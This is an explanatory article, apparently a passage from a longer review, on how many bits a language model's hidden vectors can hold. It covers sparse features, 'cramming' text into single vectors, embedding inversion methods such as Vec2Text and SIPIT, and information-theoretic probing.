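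Multiplying the effective dimension by the earlier 1.16 bits would give 143 bits. This is much too low because the strong directions stand out further from the noise and carry more than 1.16 bits each, and the weak ones still add some information.

Intrinsic-dimension studies allow for curved shapes as well. They typically use the distribution of distances from a vector to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many numbers are needed to specify a position locally. For language models, whose vectors have thousands of entries, the estimates tend to be in the tens.

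Vectors with a low intrinsic dimension can still carry many bits if the shape they lie on is long and winding enough. A thread wound through a room is one-dimensional, because a single number gives a position along it. If the thread is a kilometre long and we can distinguish points a millimetre apart, that number has a million possible values and carries about 20 bits. So these studies can't give a number of bits unless they also measure how finely the model distinguishes positions.

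### Counting sparse features

Another approach counts the concepts active in a vector. Researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a communication problem. To send a friend an activation, one can name the active features and say how strong each one is. With k active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the message takes at most about

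k × (B + log2 D) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, as their example. On average, 65 of 25,000 features are active. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, because the features explain only 93% of the variance and the missing 7% could matter to the model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257, so a token can carry at most 15.6 bits, and 1,405 bits is 90 times that ceiling.

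Their formula overcounts a little, because it pays for the order in which the features appear in the list. The exact number of bits needed to say which k of D features are active is the logarithm of the number of combinations, log2 [D! / (k! (D − k)!)]. For 100 active features out of 1,000,000:

- naming 100 features in order takes 100 × log2 1,000,000 = 1,993 bits
- the order, which doesn't matter, accounts for log2 100! = 525 of them
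- the remaining 1,468 bits say which features are active.

Strengths at 7 bits each would add 700 bits, for a total of about 2,170. This is 130 times the ceiling for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

The real figure should be lower, since the calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, while features often depend on each other. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of "animal" and "bird". Whenever "bird" is active, "animal" is too, so a good code would not use bits on both. The 1.58 bits of Zou and colleagues also depends on all combinations of 1, 0 and −1 being equally likely. Two thirds of the directions would then be active on average, or 512 of GPT-2's 768, which seems odd given that GPT-2's features are sparse.

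### More features than dimensions

GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, but the dictionary for them has 25,000 features. Researchers explain this by superposition, which means that a model can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if only a few features are active at a time.

Three arrows of equal length, drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper at 120 degrees to each other, can represent three features, although the sheet has only two dimensions. The vector is the sum of the arrows for the active features. If at most one feature is active, the vector ends at the centre or at the tip of an arrow, so we can always tell which feature is active, if any. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the vector ends at the centre, just as it does when none are active.

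The three features have four readable states, since either none is on or only one is. Four equally likely states give 2 bits. Two features at right angles can be on or off in any combination, which also gives four states and 2 bits. Adding the third feature lets the model represent another concept but adds no bits, because the model can no longer combine the features freely.

The trade is much better in a space of thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only 1/64, so the space can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. If 100 features are active at full strength, their overlaps typically add an error of √100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16 to the reading of any other feature, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature. This error is usually small enough to tell whether one particular feature is active. But checking all 1,000,000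 features one by one against a threshold of 0.5 would give about 700 false alarms, so finding the full set of active features takes a better method.

The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of bits. If each of a million features is active one time in 10,000, learning whether a given one is active yields only 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Together, the million features yield about 1,470 bits, the same as before. Doubling the dictionary to two million features, with 100 still active at a time, would add only one bit per active feature, or 100 bits.

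### The limit set by the text

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that a single active feature identifies the entire text. Naming one of these features takes 128 × log2 50,257 = 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, which is seven times 1,999. This looks like a mistake, because their formula adds 7 bits for the feature's strength to the 1,999, which gives 2,006 bits.

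The input tokens set a ceiling on the vector's information that doesn't depend on the vector's format. GPT-2 computes the vector at the 128th position from the 128 tokens up to that point, and the same tokens always produce the same vector, so the vector can't have more entropy than the tokens. That limits it to 1,999 bits, even though its 768 entries have room for 12,288 bits in FP16. If the tokens average 3.7 bits each, as in fiction, the limit is about 470 bits.

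The vector that Zhu and colleagues describe has room for 2,700 times as much information as a token, so it could not be full until the model had read about 2,700 tokens, or about 11,000 if each token carries 3.7 bits. The input also limits latent reasoning without random sampling. After a 100-token question from a vocabulary of 100,000, all the latent vectors together have at most 1,660 bits of entropy, however long they are and however many steps the model takes.

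## Testing how much text one vector can hold

The maximum amount of information a vector can store can be calculated with arithmetic alone. To measure how much of that capacity a model can use, researchers encode a text in a vector and check how much of the text the model can reproduce from it. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 14 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

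### Searching for the right vector

The embedding of a Llama 3 token carries at most 17 bits, even though it consists of thousands of numbers. Kuratov and colleagues put a vector that belongs to no token in front of a text, and searched for numbers that make the model reproduce the text. The search has five steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that everything specific to the text has to go into the vector.
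2. Fill a vector m with random numbers and place it before the text t_1, …, t_N.
3. Run the model and note the probability p that it gives to each correct token, based on m and the correct tokens before it.
4. Add up log2(1/p) over the whole text, work out how each entry of m affects this total, and shift every entry slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 5,000 times, or until the model's first choice is correct at every position.

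The search for each text's vector takes between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Coconut's latent vectors enter the model through the same input slot, but they come from the model's own output rather than a search.

The study uses three scores. Decoding capacity is the length of the longest text for which the model gets more than 99% of the tokens right:

L_max = max { L : accuracy(t_1 … t_L | m) > 0.99 }.

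Token gain leaves out the tokens that the model would have guessed anyway:

C_tokens = (correct tokens with m) − (correct tokens without m).

Information gain is the fall in the text's total cross-entropy, in bits:

C_H = H_LM − H_LM+m, where H = Σ log2(1/p).

In the earlier example, the sentence "The medicine does not work for children." carried 30.15 bits. If a vector raises the probability of each of its eight tokens to 0.99, each token has 0.0145 bits left, or 0.12 in total, so the information gain is 30.03 bits. The model now predicts all eight tokens correctly. If it would have predicted "not" and the full stop correctly without the vector, the token gain is 6.

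### Books, fan fiction and random words

Kuratov and colleagues used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The models may have seen the books during training, but not the fan fiction. No model could have learned to predict the random words.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
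|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 bits | 1,108 bits |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 1,600 bits | 2,062 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 1,568 tokens (roughly 1,200 words) of a book from one vector. It reached the same length with fan fiction, so having the books in its training data made no noticeable difference. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, had results similar to those of the small Llama model.

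Measured capacity depends on the model that reads the vector as well as on the vector's size. The three models in the middle of the table have vectors of the same length and therefore the same storage limit. But on text from books, Llama-3.2-1B recovered 2.7 times as many bits from its vector as Pythia-1.4B did.

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce only half as many tokens from random words as from books, but the information gain was nearly the same. This suggests that a vector's capacity is limited by the text's cross-entropy rather than its length. To check, Kuratov and colleagues compared each text's total cross-entropy with and without the vector. Each model reproduced texts without errors when their cross-entropy without the vector was below a certain threshold. For texts above the threshold, the vector reduced the cross-entropy by a roughly constant number of bits.

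If the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B is 4,866 bits, a text that averages 3 bits per token fits in one vector if it has up to about 1,620 tokens. At 6 bits per token, the limit is about 810 tokens. A text of 7,000 bits doesn't fit, and the vector would leave about 2,130 bits of uncertainty.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) added tokens to a vector one at a time and found that surprising tokens generally took more optimisation steps than predictable ones. The rank correlation between surprise and number of steps was 0.44 to 0.59 in four models, a clear relationship, though other factors may also affect the number of steps.

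More vectors hold more text. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, slightly fewer than the 512 it recovered from one. Kuratov and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Llama-3.1-8B could store *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, in 128 vectors.

### Two percentages for one vector

A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A Llama token takes about 17 bits, so the vector can hold up to 3,862 tokens. There are two ways to calculate how full the vector is.

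| Llama-3.1-8B | Gained | Ceiling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, in tokens | 1,094 | 3,862 | 28% |
| Books, in bits | 4,866 | 65,536 | 7.4% |
| Random words, in tokens | 623 | 3,862 | 16% |
| Random words, in bits | 4,541 | 65,536 | 6.9% |

The percentages in tokens are higher because each gained token is counted as a full 17 bits. For the books, the information gain was 4,866 / 1,094 = 4.45 bits per gained token, since the model could narrow down the options from the preceding words. Counting 17 bits instead of 4.45 inflates the result by a factor of 3.8, from 7.4% to 28%.

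For random words, the information gain was 7.3 bits per gained token, so the two percentages are closer together. The share in bits is a better measure of the vector because it hardly changes with the type of text. It equals about 1.2 bits per number in the vector. The noise test on SONAR gave almost the same figure, 1.16, probably by coincidence. That test gave a rough upper limit for a different kind of vector, whereas the search gives a lower bound.

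The number of bits also depends on how well the model predicts text without the vector. Llama's predictions don't account for the random words coming from a list of 100,000, so its cross-entropy is higher than their true entropy of 16.6 bits per word. Part of the information gain may come from repeatedly correcting this error. At 16.6 bits or more per word, 4,541 bits correspond to at most 273 random words.

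Whether the thousandfold claim holds depends again on how we measure a token's information. The 4,866 bits are 287 times the 17-bit maximum for a Llama token, and a vector would need about 14,300 numbers to reach a ratio of 1,000 at the same density. But one vector holds more than a thousand typical tokens of ordinary prose. That comparison is fair here because both figures count only information the model could not already predict. By this measure, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold about a thousand times as much as a token, provided that somebody searches for the right vector.

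The 1,568-fold compression refers to the number of input positions. One vector replaces 1,568 embeddings, which makes the model's input much shorter. The vector doesn't save memory, though. It takes up 8,192 bytes, and Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the text it replaces takes up only about 0.8 times as much. Ordinary compression programs would halve the size of that text.

### Writing the text without help

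During the search and the scoring, the model sees the correct earlier tokens even if it predicted them wrongly, which is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text by itself, it continues from its own predictions, so one wrong token near the beginning can make everything after it wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues stopped the search at about 99% accuracy and let Llama-3.1-8B generate the text from the vector alone. On average, it got only 0.4% of the tokens right. The about 1% of tokens that were still wrong when the search stopped always included the first two.

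Their own method, progressive cramming, starts with a vector for the first token only. Once the model gets that token right, they add the second and continue the search from the same vector. They keep adding tokens until the search can no longer find a vector that reproduces all of them within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits on average. With an extra term that kept the activations in the first four layers close to those for the original text, it reached 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits, or 8.6% of the ceiling.

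Even 100% accuracy under teacher forcing didn't guarantee a perfect text. When the model generated freely from the basic method's vectors, it got about 68% of the tokens right. Tarasov and colleagues list 100% in their main results but explain the drop in an appendix. The search stops as soon as the correct token is barely ahead of the runner-up. Token-by-token generation adds the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can put the runner-up ahead.

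One remedy is to generate with exactly the same calculation as in training, which does not reduce capacity. Another is to continue the search until every correct token has a clear lead. With this rule alone, Llama-3.1-8B generated texts of 1,744 tokens on average at 97% accuracy. When the search also gave extra weight to tokens whose lead was still too small, the model reproduced the texts without errors, but their average length fell to 843 tokens. Texts that must be copied exactly under ordinary generation can therefore be expected to reach only about half of the longest lengths.

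Requiring a clear lead also affects the information gain. In one series of tests, Tarasov and colleagues varied how confident the search made the model in the correct tokens. At one setting, the vectors held 1,557 tokens and the information gain was 2,141 bits. At another, they held 1,509 tokens and the gain was 4,834 bits. The first vectors identified the texts just as well but gave the correct tokens smaller leads, so information gain can understate how much text a vector identifies.

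Qwen3-8B's vector held far fewer tokens, 774, even though it has 4,096 numbers, as many as Llama-3.1-8B's. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the model's first layer and briefly retrained it to compensate, the vector held 119 tokens. With two, four and eight layers, it held 180, 304 and 625. A deeper model can apparently recover more text from a vector of the same size. Neither study tested models with more than 8 billion parameters, so the capacity of much larger models is unknown. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and vectors of 16,384 numbers, which would hold about 19,500 bits at 1.2 bits per number. That estimate is only a guess, because the results for Llama, Qwen and Pythia differed so much.

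### Storing a text and using it

A model that can recite a text from a vector may be unable to answer questions about the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B normally answered 63% correctly when given five solved examples first.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Examples and question as text | 63% |
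| A random vector, then examples and question as text | 63% |
| Examples in an optimised vector, question as text | 48% |
| Examples and question in an optimised vector | 0% |

In the last case, none of the outputs contained a recognisable answer. The random vector did almost no harm, so the damage must have come from the numbers the search found.

An optimised vector can lower a model's accuracy even when the model already has the full text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They left the whole passage in place and put its vector in front. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. When they stopped the first few layers from attending to the vector, accuracy returned to normal, but the model could no longer recite the passage from the vector. The early computation that unpacks the vector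 into text also seems to disrupt the model's normal use of the passage.

Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the search finds ways to steer the model, which need not encode meaning that the model can use in other tasks. The vector must still identify the text when a frozen model recites a new sequence of random words from it, because the model's weights can't contain that sequence. The experiment measures a high capacity, but a model that has to answer questions may be able to use almost none of the information in the same vector.

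This seriously weakens the 1,568-token result as evidence about latent reasoning. A reasoning step has to combine and change intermediate results, which is more like answering a question than reciting a passage. A model trained to use such vectors might do better, since these models had never seen one before. The search also optimised only for recitation.

### Reading the whole text in one step

Even when the model recites well, the vector doesn't do all the work, because each token helps the model predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. They gave a frozen model a vector e followed by copies of a second vector m:

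e, m, m, …, m.

The row has as many vectors as the text has tokens, and the model predicts all the tokens in a single pass without receiving any of the text as input. Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 724 tokens of natural text this way, again at 99% accuracy.

For natural text, the one-step test typically recovered about half as much information as token-by-token generation, and in some cases only a fifth. For random words, the two methods differed little. This makes sense because earlier words help a model predict the next word of a story but hardly help with a random list. In the one-step test, the vectors have to supply the information that the model would otherwise infer from the earlier words.

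The second vector was essential, since the model couldn't reliably produce even two tokens from copies of a single vector. Yet Mezentsev and Oseledets could use the same m for 256 different texts if they tried enough random starting points, so m may mainly help the model organise the reading. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) follows up on what the two vectors encode and proposes training a separate model to predict them from earlier text. The frozen model would then turn the predicted vectors into a continuation.

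One-step reading was on average 279 times faster than token-by-token generation. That figure excludes the search for the vectors, which takes thousands of steps for each text.

### Encoders that work without a long search

A practical system can't take 20 minutes to process each passage, so it needs an encoder, a network that quickly turns any text into vectors. Encoders store far fewer tokens per vector, and some preserve only the gist.

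The in-context autoencoder compresses a text into a few vectors using a language model with a small add-on, and an unmodified copy of the model reads them. Gist tokens replace a prompt with vectors meant to produce the same behaviour rather than preserve the exact wording. Kuratov and colleagues give figures for both methods, and for 500xCompressor, which stores keys and values for every layer. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) packs four tokens into a vector and trains a model to predict the next vector instead of the next token. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) turns text into an image and encodes the image.

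*GradMem* (2026) uses a method between an encoder and a full search. After training for the task, it writes a text into a vector with one or two optimisation steps. With Llama-3.2-3B, it stored 32 tokens in one vector at 99% accuracy. The full search stored 1,024 tokens in one vector for the same model.

| Method | Tokens per vector | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | 4 | enough to follow the prompt |
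| *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* | 4 | over 99.9% of tokens |
| *DeepSeek-OCR* | up to 10 | about 97% of the text |
| *DeepSeek-OCR* | 20 | about 60% of the text |
| Gist tokens | up to 26 | similar behaviour, with a minor loss |
| *GradMem* | 32 | 99% of tokens |
| 500xCompressor | up to 480 | a usable prompt, with a substantial loss of quality |
| SONAR | up to 512 | a close paraphrase, with errors |
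| Search for each text, Llama-3.1-8B | up to 1,568 | 99% of tokens under teacher forcing |

The middle column is only a rough guide to information density, because the vectors in this table differ in length and 500xCompressor uses a set of vectors across the layers for each compressed position.

*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tests SONAR on paragraphs from the review itself. Most of the wording survived, but a remark that one can encode in French and decode in English came back with the languages swapped. Another system, T5 Bottleneck, reproduced the text much less accurately and changed its own name to "TomatoBox". SONAR's version would score highly on a measure based on matching words, even though it reverses the claim.

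Encoders may do worse than the search partly because the vectors that reproduce a given text are scattered. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text from different random starting points, the vectors they found were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on a straight line between two solutions reproduced the text with errors. An encoder would have to learn to map texts to vectors with no obvious place for a text or for others similar to it. The scatter also uses up capacity. If 1,024 distinguishable vectors all produce the same text, 10 bits of the vector make no difference to the output.

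Tarasov and colleagues tested whether the solutions for different texts share a set of directions. For the small model SmolLM2-1.7B, they found 256 directions that worked for 50 texts at once, with an average of 742 tokens per vector. When they kept these directions for 50 new texts and searched only for the best mixture of them, the average fell to 9 tokens.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) reports almost perfect recall from the embeddings of models trained to regenerate their input. The embeddings of ordinary language models contained relatively little information about the input, however much data and computing power went into training. Badger attributes this to next-token prediction, which doesn't require a model to preserve everything it has read. An ordinary activation may therefore hold much less information than a vector found by the search, even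 if both have 4,096 numbers.

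## Measuring what a vector holds in ordinary use

A search can pack more than a thousand tokens into one vector, but a model does no such search when it runs normally. Formally, an ordinary activation holds all the information in the text the model has read, so calculating the mutual information between the two would give a correct but almost useless result.

### Why the formal answer is "everything"

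Let X be a text, Z the vectors that one layer computes from it, and Y a property of the text, such as its topic. Since Z depends only on X, it can't carry more information about Y than X does:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data processing inequality. It applies to all of a layer's positions taken together, because a single position can gain information from earlier positions through attention.

Suppose the mapping from texts to vectors is injective, or one-to-one, meaning that different texts always produce different vectors. In principle, someone could then work out which text produced a given vector, so I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) for every property Y. In the earlier example, the sentence "The medicine does not work for children." carried 30.15 bits, and the vector at its full stop would carry the same amount.

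Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts normally produce different vectors. Their theorem holds for the last token's vector alone, and for random weights as well as trained ones. We therefore can't use a vector's mutual information with the text to distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one.

### The proof and its limits

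The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function h of the model's weights. A transformer consists of smooth operations such as multiplications and exponentials, so h is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. In the second case, weights chosen at random have zero probability of making the two vectors equal.

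One set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one. Each training step can stretch or bend the range of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set with zero volume, so the probability stays at one after any finite number of steps.

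The theorem assumes exact real numbers, smooth activation functions and plain gradient descent. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that such proofs don't cover clipping or low-precision training. Developers of large models commonly use both, so the evidence for real models comes mainly from tests.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model, were identical. Von Strauss also found no identical pairs in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded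 to 8 bits, but found a small number when activations were rounded to 4 bits.

A model also can't give every possible long text its own vector. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues note in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers work with a finite number of bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for at most 3,862 Llama tokens, so some longer texts must share a vector. Nearly all possible texts of that length are jumbles that nobody would write, so this limit matters little in practice.

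A more serious limit is that the theorem counts two vectors as different however small the difference is. It shows that the text can be recovered in principle, but not how much work the recovery takes.

### Recovering a text from every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

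SIPIT only has to find one unknown token at a time, which takes at most 15.6 bits for GPT-2. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much any single vector holds. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SIPIT as reconstructing the text from the last token's vector, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave that task to future work.

More search can recover much more of the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's vectors for ten-token prompts from the web. A quick version recovered 35% of the prompts exactly, a longer one 66.9%, and the most thorough one 97.5%, although the vectors held the same information each time. Most errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

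### Recovering a text from one vector

Researchers first recovered text from single vectors using embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search engines. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Vec2Text. One network produces a first guess at the text from its vector. The embedding model then converts the guess into a vector, and a second network corrects the guess using the difference between the two vectors. The embedding and correction steps can repeat many times.

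For 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates in each round raised this to 92%. With vectors from an OpenAI model, the same procedure recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens.

At 3.7 bits per token, a 32-token passage carries about 118 bits. The vectors from the Wikipedia test have 768 entries, so at 16 bits each they can hold at most 12,288 bits, and the passage takes up about 1% of that. Exact recovery shows that one vector can hold the information in 32 ordinary tokens. The low score for longer texts again gives only a lower bound on what their vectors hold.

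Later methods need less preparation. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recover the key meaning of a text without training a separate network for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no examples of texts paired with their vectors but must be able to query the embedding model.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. From GTR-base, the embedding model behind the 92% result, they recovered only 14.8% and 11.1%. They allowed five corrections with a single candidate, and their networks were trained on different texts. The share of texts recovered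 from the same embedding model can therefore vary widely with the method and the texts.

Embedding models learn to summarise a whole text in one vector, whereas a language model's last-token vector only has to help predict what comes next. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert last-token vectors into the input format of a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the text. The system recovered roughly half the words of 16-token Wikipedia passages. Its performance collapsed when they trained it on vectors paired with unrelated texts, so the recovered words didn't come only from the second model's knowledge of Wikipedia.

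The topic survived better than the details. For example, a passage about the 37th Academy Awards and 18 films came back as one about the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64 tokens, while scores for similarity in meaning fell more slowly.

Badger also trained decoders on last-token vectors but scored them on predicting the right token at each position, which is stricter than counting shared words.

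| Source of the vector | Text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (Morris and colleagues) | 32 tokens | 92% of texts exactly |
| GTR-base (Elaasar and Lopes) | 60 to 80 characters | 11.1 to 14.8% of instructions exactly |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (Morris and colleagues) | about 32 tokens | 60.9% of texts exactly |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (Morris and colleagues) | about 81 tokens | 8% of texts exactly |
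| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 (Zhao, He and colleagues) | 16 tokens | about half the words |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters (Badger) | 16 tokens | 34.8% of tokens |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters (Badger) | 512 tokens | 5.3% of tokens |

### Usable information

If the vectors are one-to-one, every row of the table would read 100% for a reader with unlimited computing power. The actual percentages depend on the particular reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines information relative to what a reader can compute. In the paper's example, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

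The definition starts with a set 𝒱 of readers, for example all linear classifiers. A reader f receives a vector x and gives a probability to each possible value y of the property. H_𝒱(Y|X) is the lowest average of log2(1/p) that any reader in the set achieves, where p is the probability it gave to the correct value. H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity for readers that don't see the vector. The usable information is the difference:

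I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

If the set contains every possible function, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the vector can increase the quantity. Suppose one number in a vector is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural, and another is 1 if the verb is plural. All four combinations are equally likely, and we want to know whether the subject and verb disagree.

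| Subject plural | Verb plural | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers determine whether the subject and verb disagree, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Disagreement is equally common whether the subject is singular or plural, and the same is true of the verb, so the best this classifier can do is give a 50% chance of disagreement every time, and the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes a third number that is 1 when the other two differ, the same classifier can read the answer from it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. Much of what a model's layers do is make facts that the text already implies easier to read in this way.

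Badger's results give a rough idea of how many bits a trained decoder can get from a vector. In one test, the decoder had to reproduce 512 tokens from a single vector of 512 numbers. It needed 0.62 fewer bits per token with a trained language model's vector than with an untrained model's. Over 512 tokens, this adds up to about 317 bits, or 4% of the 8,192 bits the vector can hold in a 16-bit format. The sum counts some information repeatedly, because a single fact about the topic makes many words easier to guess. It also leaves out whatever the decoder could get from the untrained model's vector. Badger limited the decoders' training to about 24 hours on one H100 processor, and longer training might find more.

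### Training a probe

Reconstructing a whole text is a demanding test. Researchers more often ask whether a vector reveals one particular property, using a probe. To find out whether a vector shows that the subject of a sentence is plural, they would proceed as follows:

1. Collect sentences with singular and plural subjects and label them.
2. Run the model on them and save the vector at a chosen layer and position.
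3. Train the probe to predict the labels from some of the vectors.
4. Measure log2(1/p) for the correct labels of sentences it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat the procedure with a control task.

In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. If it predicts the real labels with 97% accuracy and the random ones with 95%, most of its success may come from memorising. If it scored only 60% on the random labels, that would be better evidence that the vectors themselves make the property easy to read.

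Suppose half the subjects are plural, so the uncertainty without the vector is 1 bit. If the probe reduces it to 0.2 bits on new sentences, the usable information is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits. A probe that is equally confident in every case, and whose confidence matches its accuracy, would have to be right about 97% of the time to reach this figure. A probe that is certain and correct in 80% of cases but gives even odds in the rest would also leave 0.2 bits, although its accuracy would be only 90%.

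This result shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number, for sentences like those in the test, and that this type of probe can extract them. The remaining 0.2 bits may be missing from the vector, or the probe may be unable to extract them. The 0.8 bits also don't measure the vector's total content. Twenty such properties would add up to less than 16 bits if they overlapped, as the number of the subject and the number of the verb usually do.

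The property may also be just as readable from the model's earlier layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the information a vector adds to another source. If a probe gets 0.7 bits from the subject's embedding alone, because most English plurals end in "s", and 0.8 bits from the embedding and a later vector together, the later vector adds only 0.1 bits.

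A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to test. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a vector in words and rebuild it from the description, don't need a list of properties.

### Counting the effort

A probe can reach the same final score on two properties even if it needed a hundred examples to learn one and ten thousand to learn the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this effort. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the vectors. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

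In the online version of this code, Alice sends the first batch of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they retrain it after every batch. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Here are invented figures for 10,000 labels that would take 10,000 bits without the vectors:

| Labels | Easy property, bits per label | Hard property, bits per label |
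|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2,350 bits | 6,355 bits |

After training on all 10,000 labels, both probes might reach 0.2 bits on new sentences, so they would score the same on an ordinary test. The description length shows that the hard property took far more examples to learn. Voita and Titov report that their results were also more stable than those of standard probes.

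### Measuring the text instead of the vector

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised an objection to probing that follows from the data processing inequality. If a probe is meant to estimate the mutual information between vectors and a linguistic property, researchers should use the strongest one available. But a strong enough probe could undo the model's processing and work out the property from the text. Its score would then reflect how well the text determines the property, and every one-to-one representation would get the same score. In their experiments, the vectors removed on average 88% of the uncertainty about parts of speech and 80% of the uncertainty about grammatical relations. By their argument, the text contains at least as much information about both.

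The objection is sound for mutual information. Usable information avoids it by fixing the set of readers in advance, and description length avoids it by accounting for the difficulty of learning. Both measure how easy a property is to read, which depends on the choice of reader, so a critic can always question that choice.

The best decoder for measuring the information in a vector depends on the purpose of the measurement. A test of whether an attacker could steal private text should use the strongest decoder available. For measuring what the model itself can use, a linear probe is a reasonable substitute for the next layer, because that layer also begins by multiplying the vector by matrices. The match is approximate because the layer then applies non-linear operations, and its matrices may discard the direction that the probe uses.

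### Present or used

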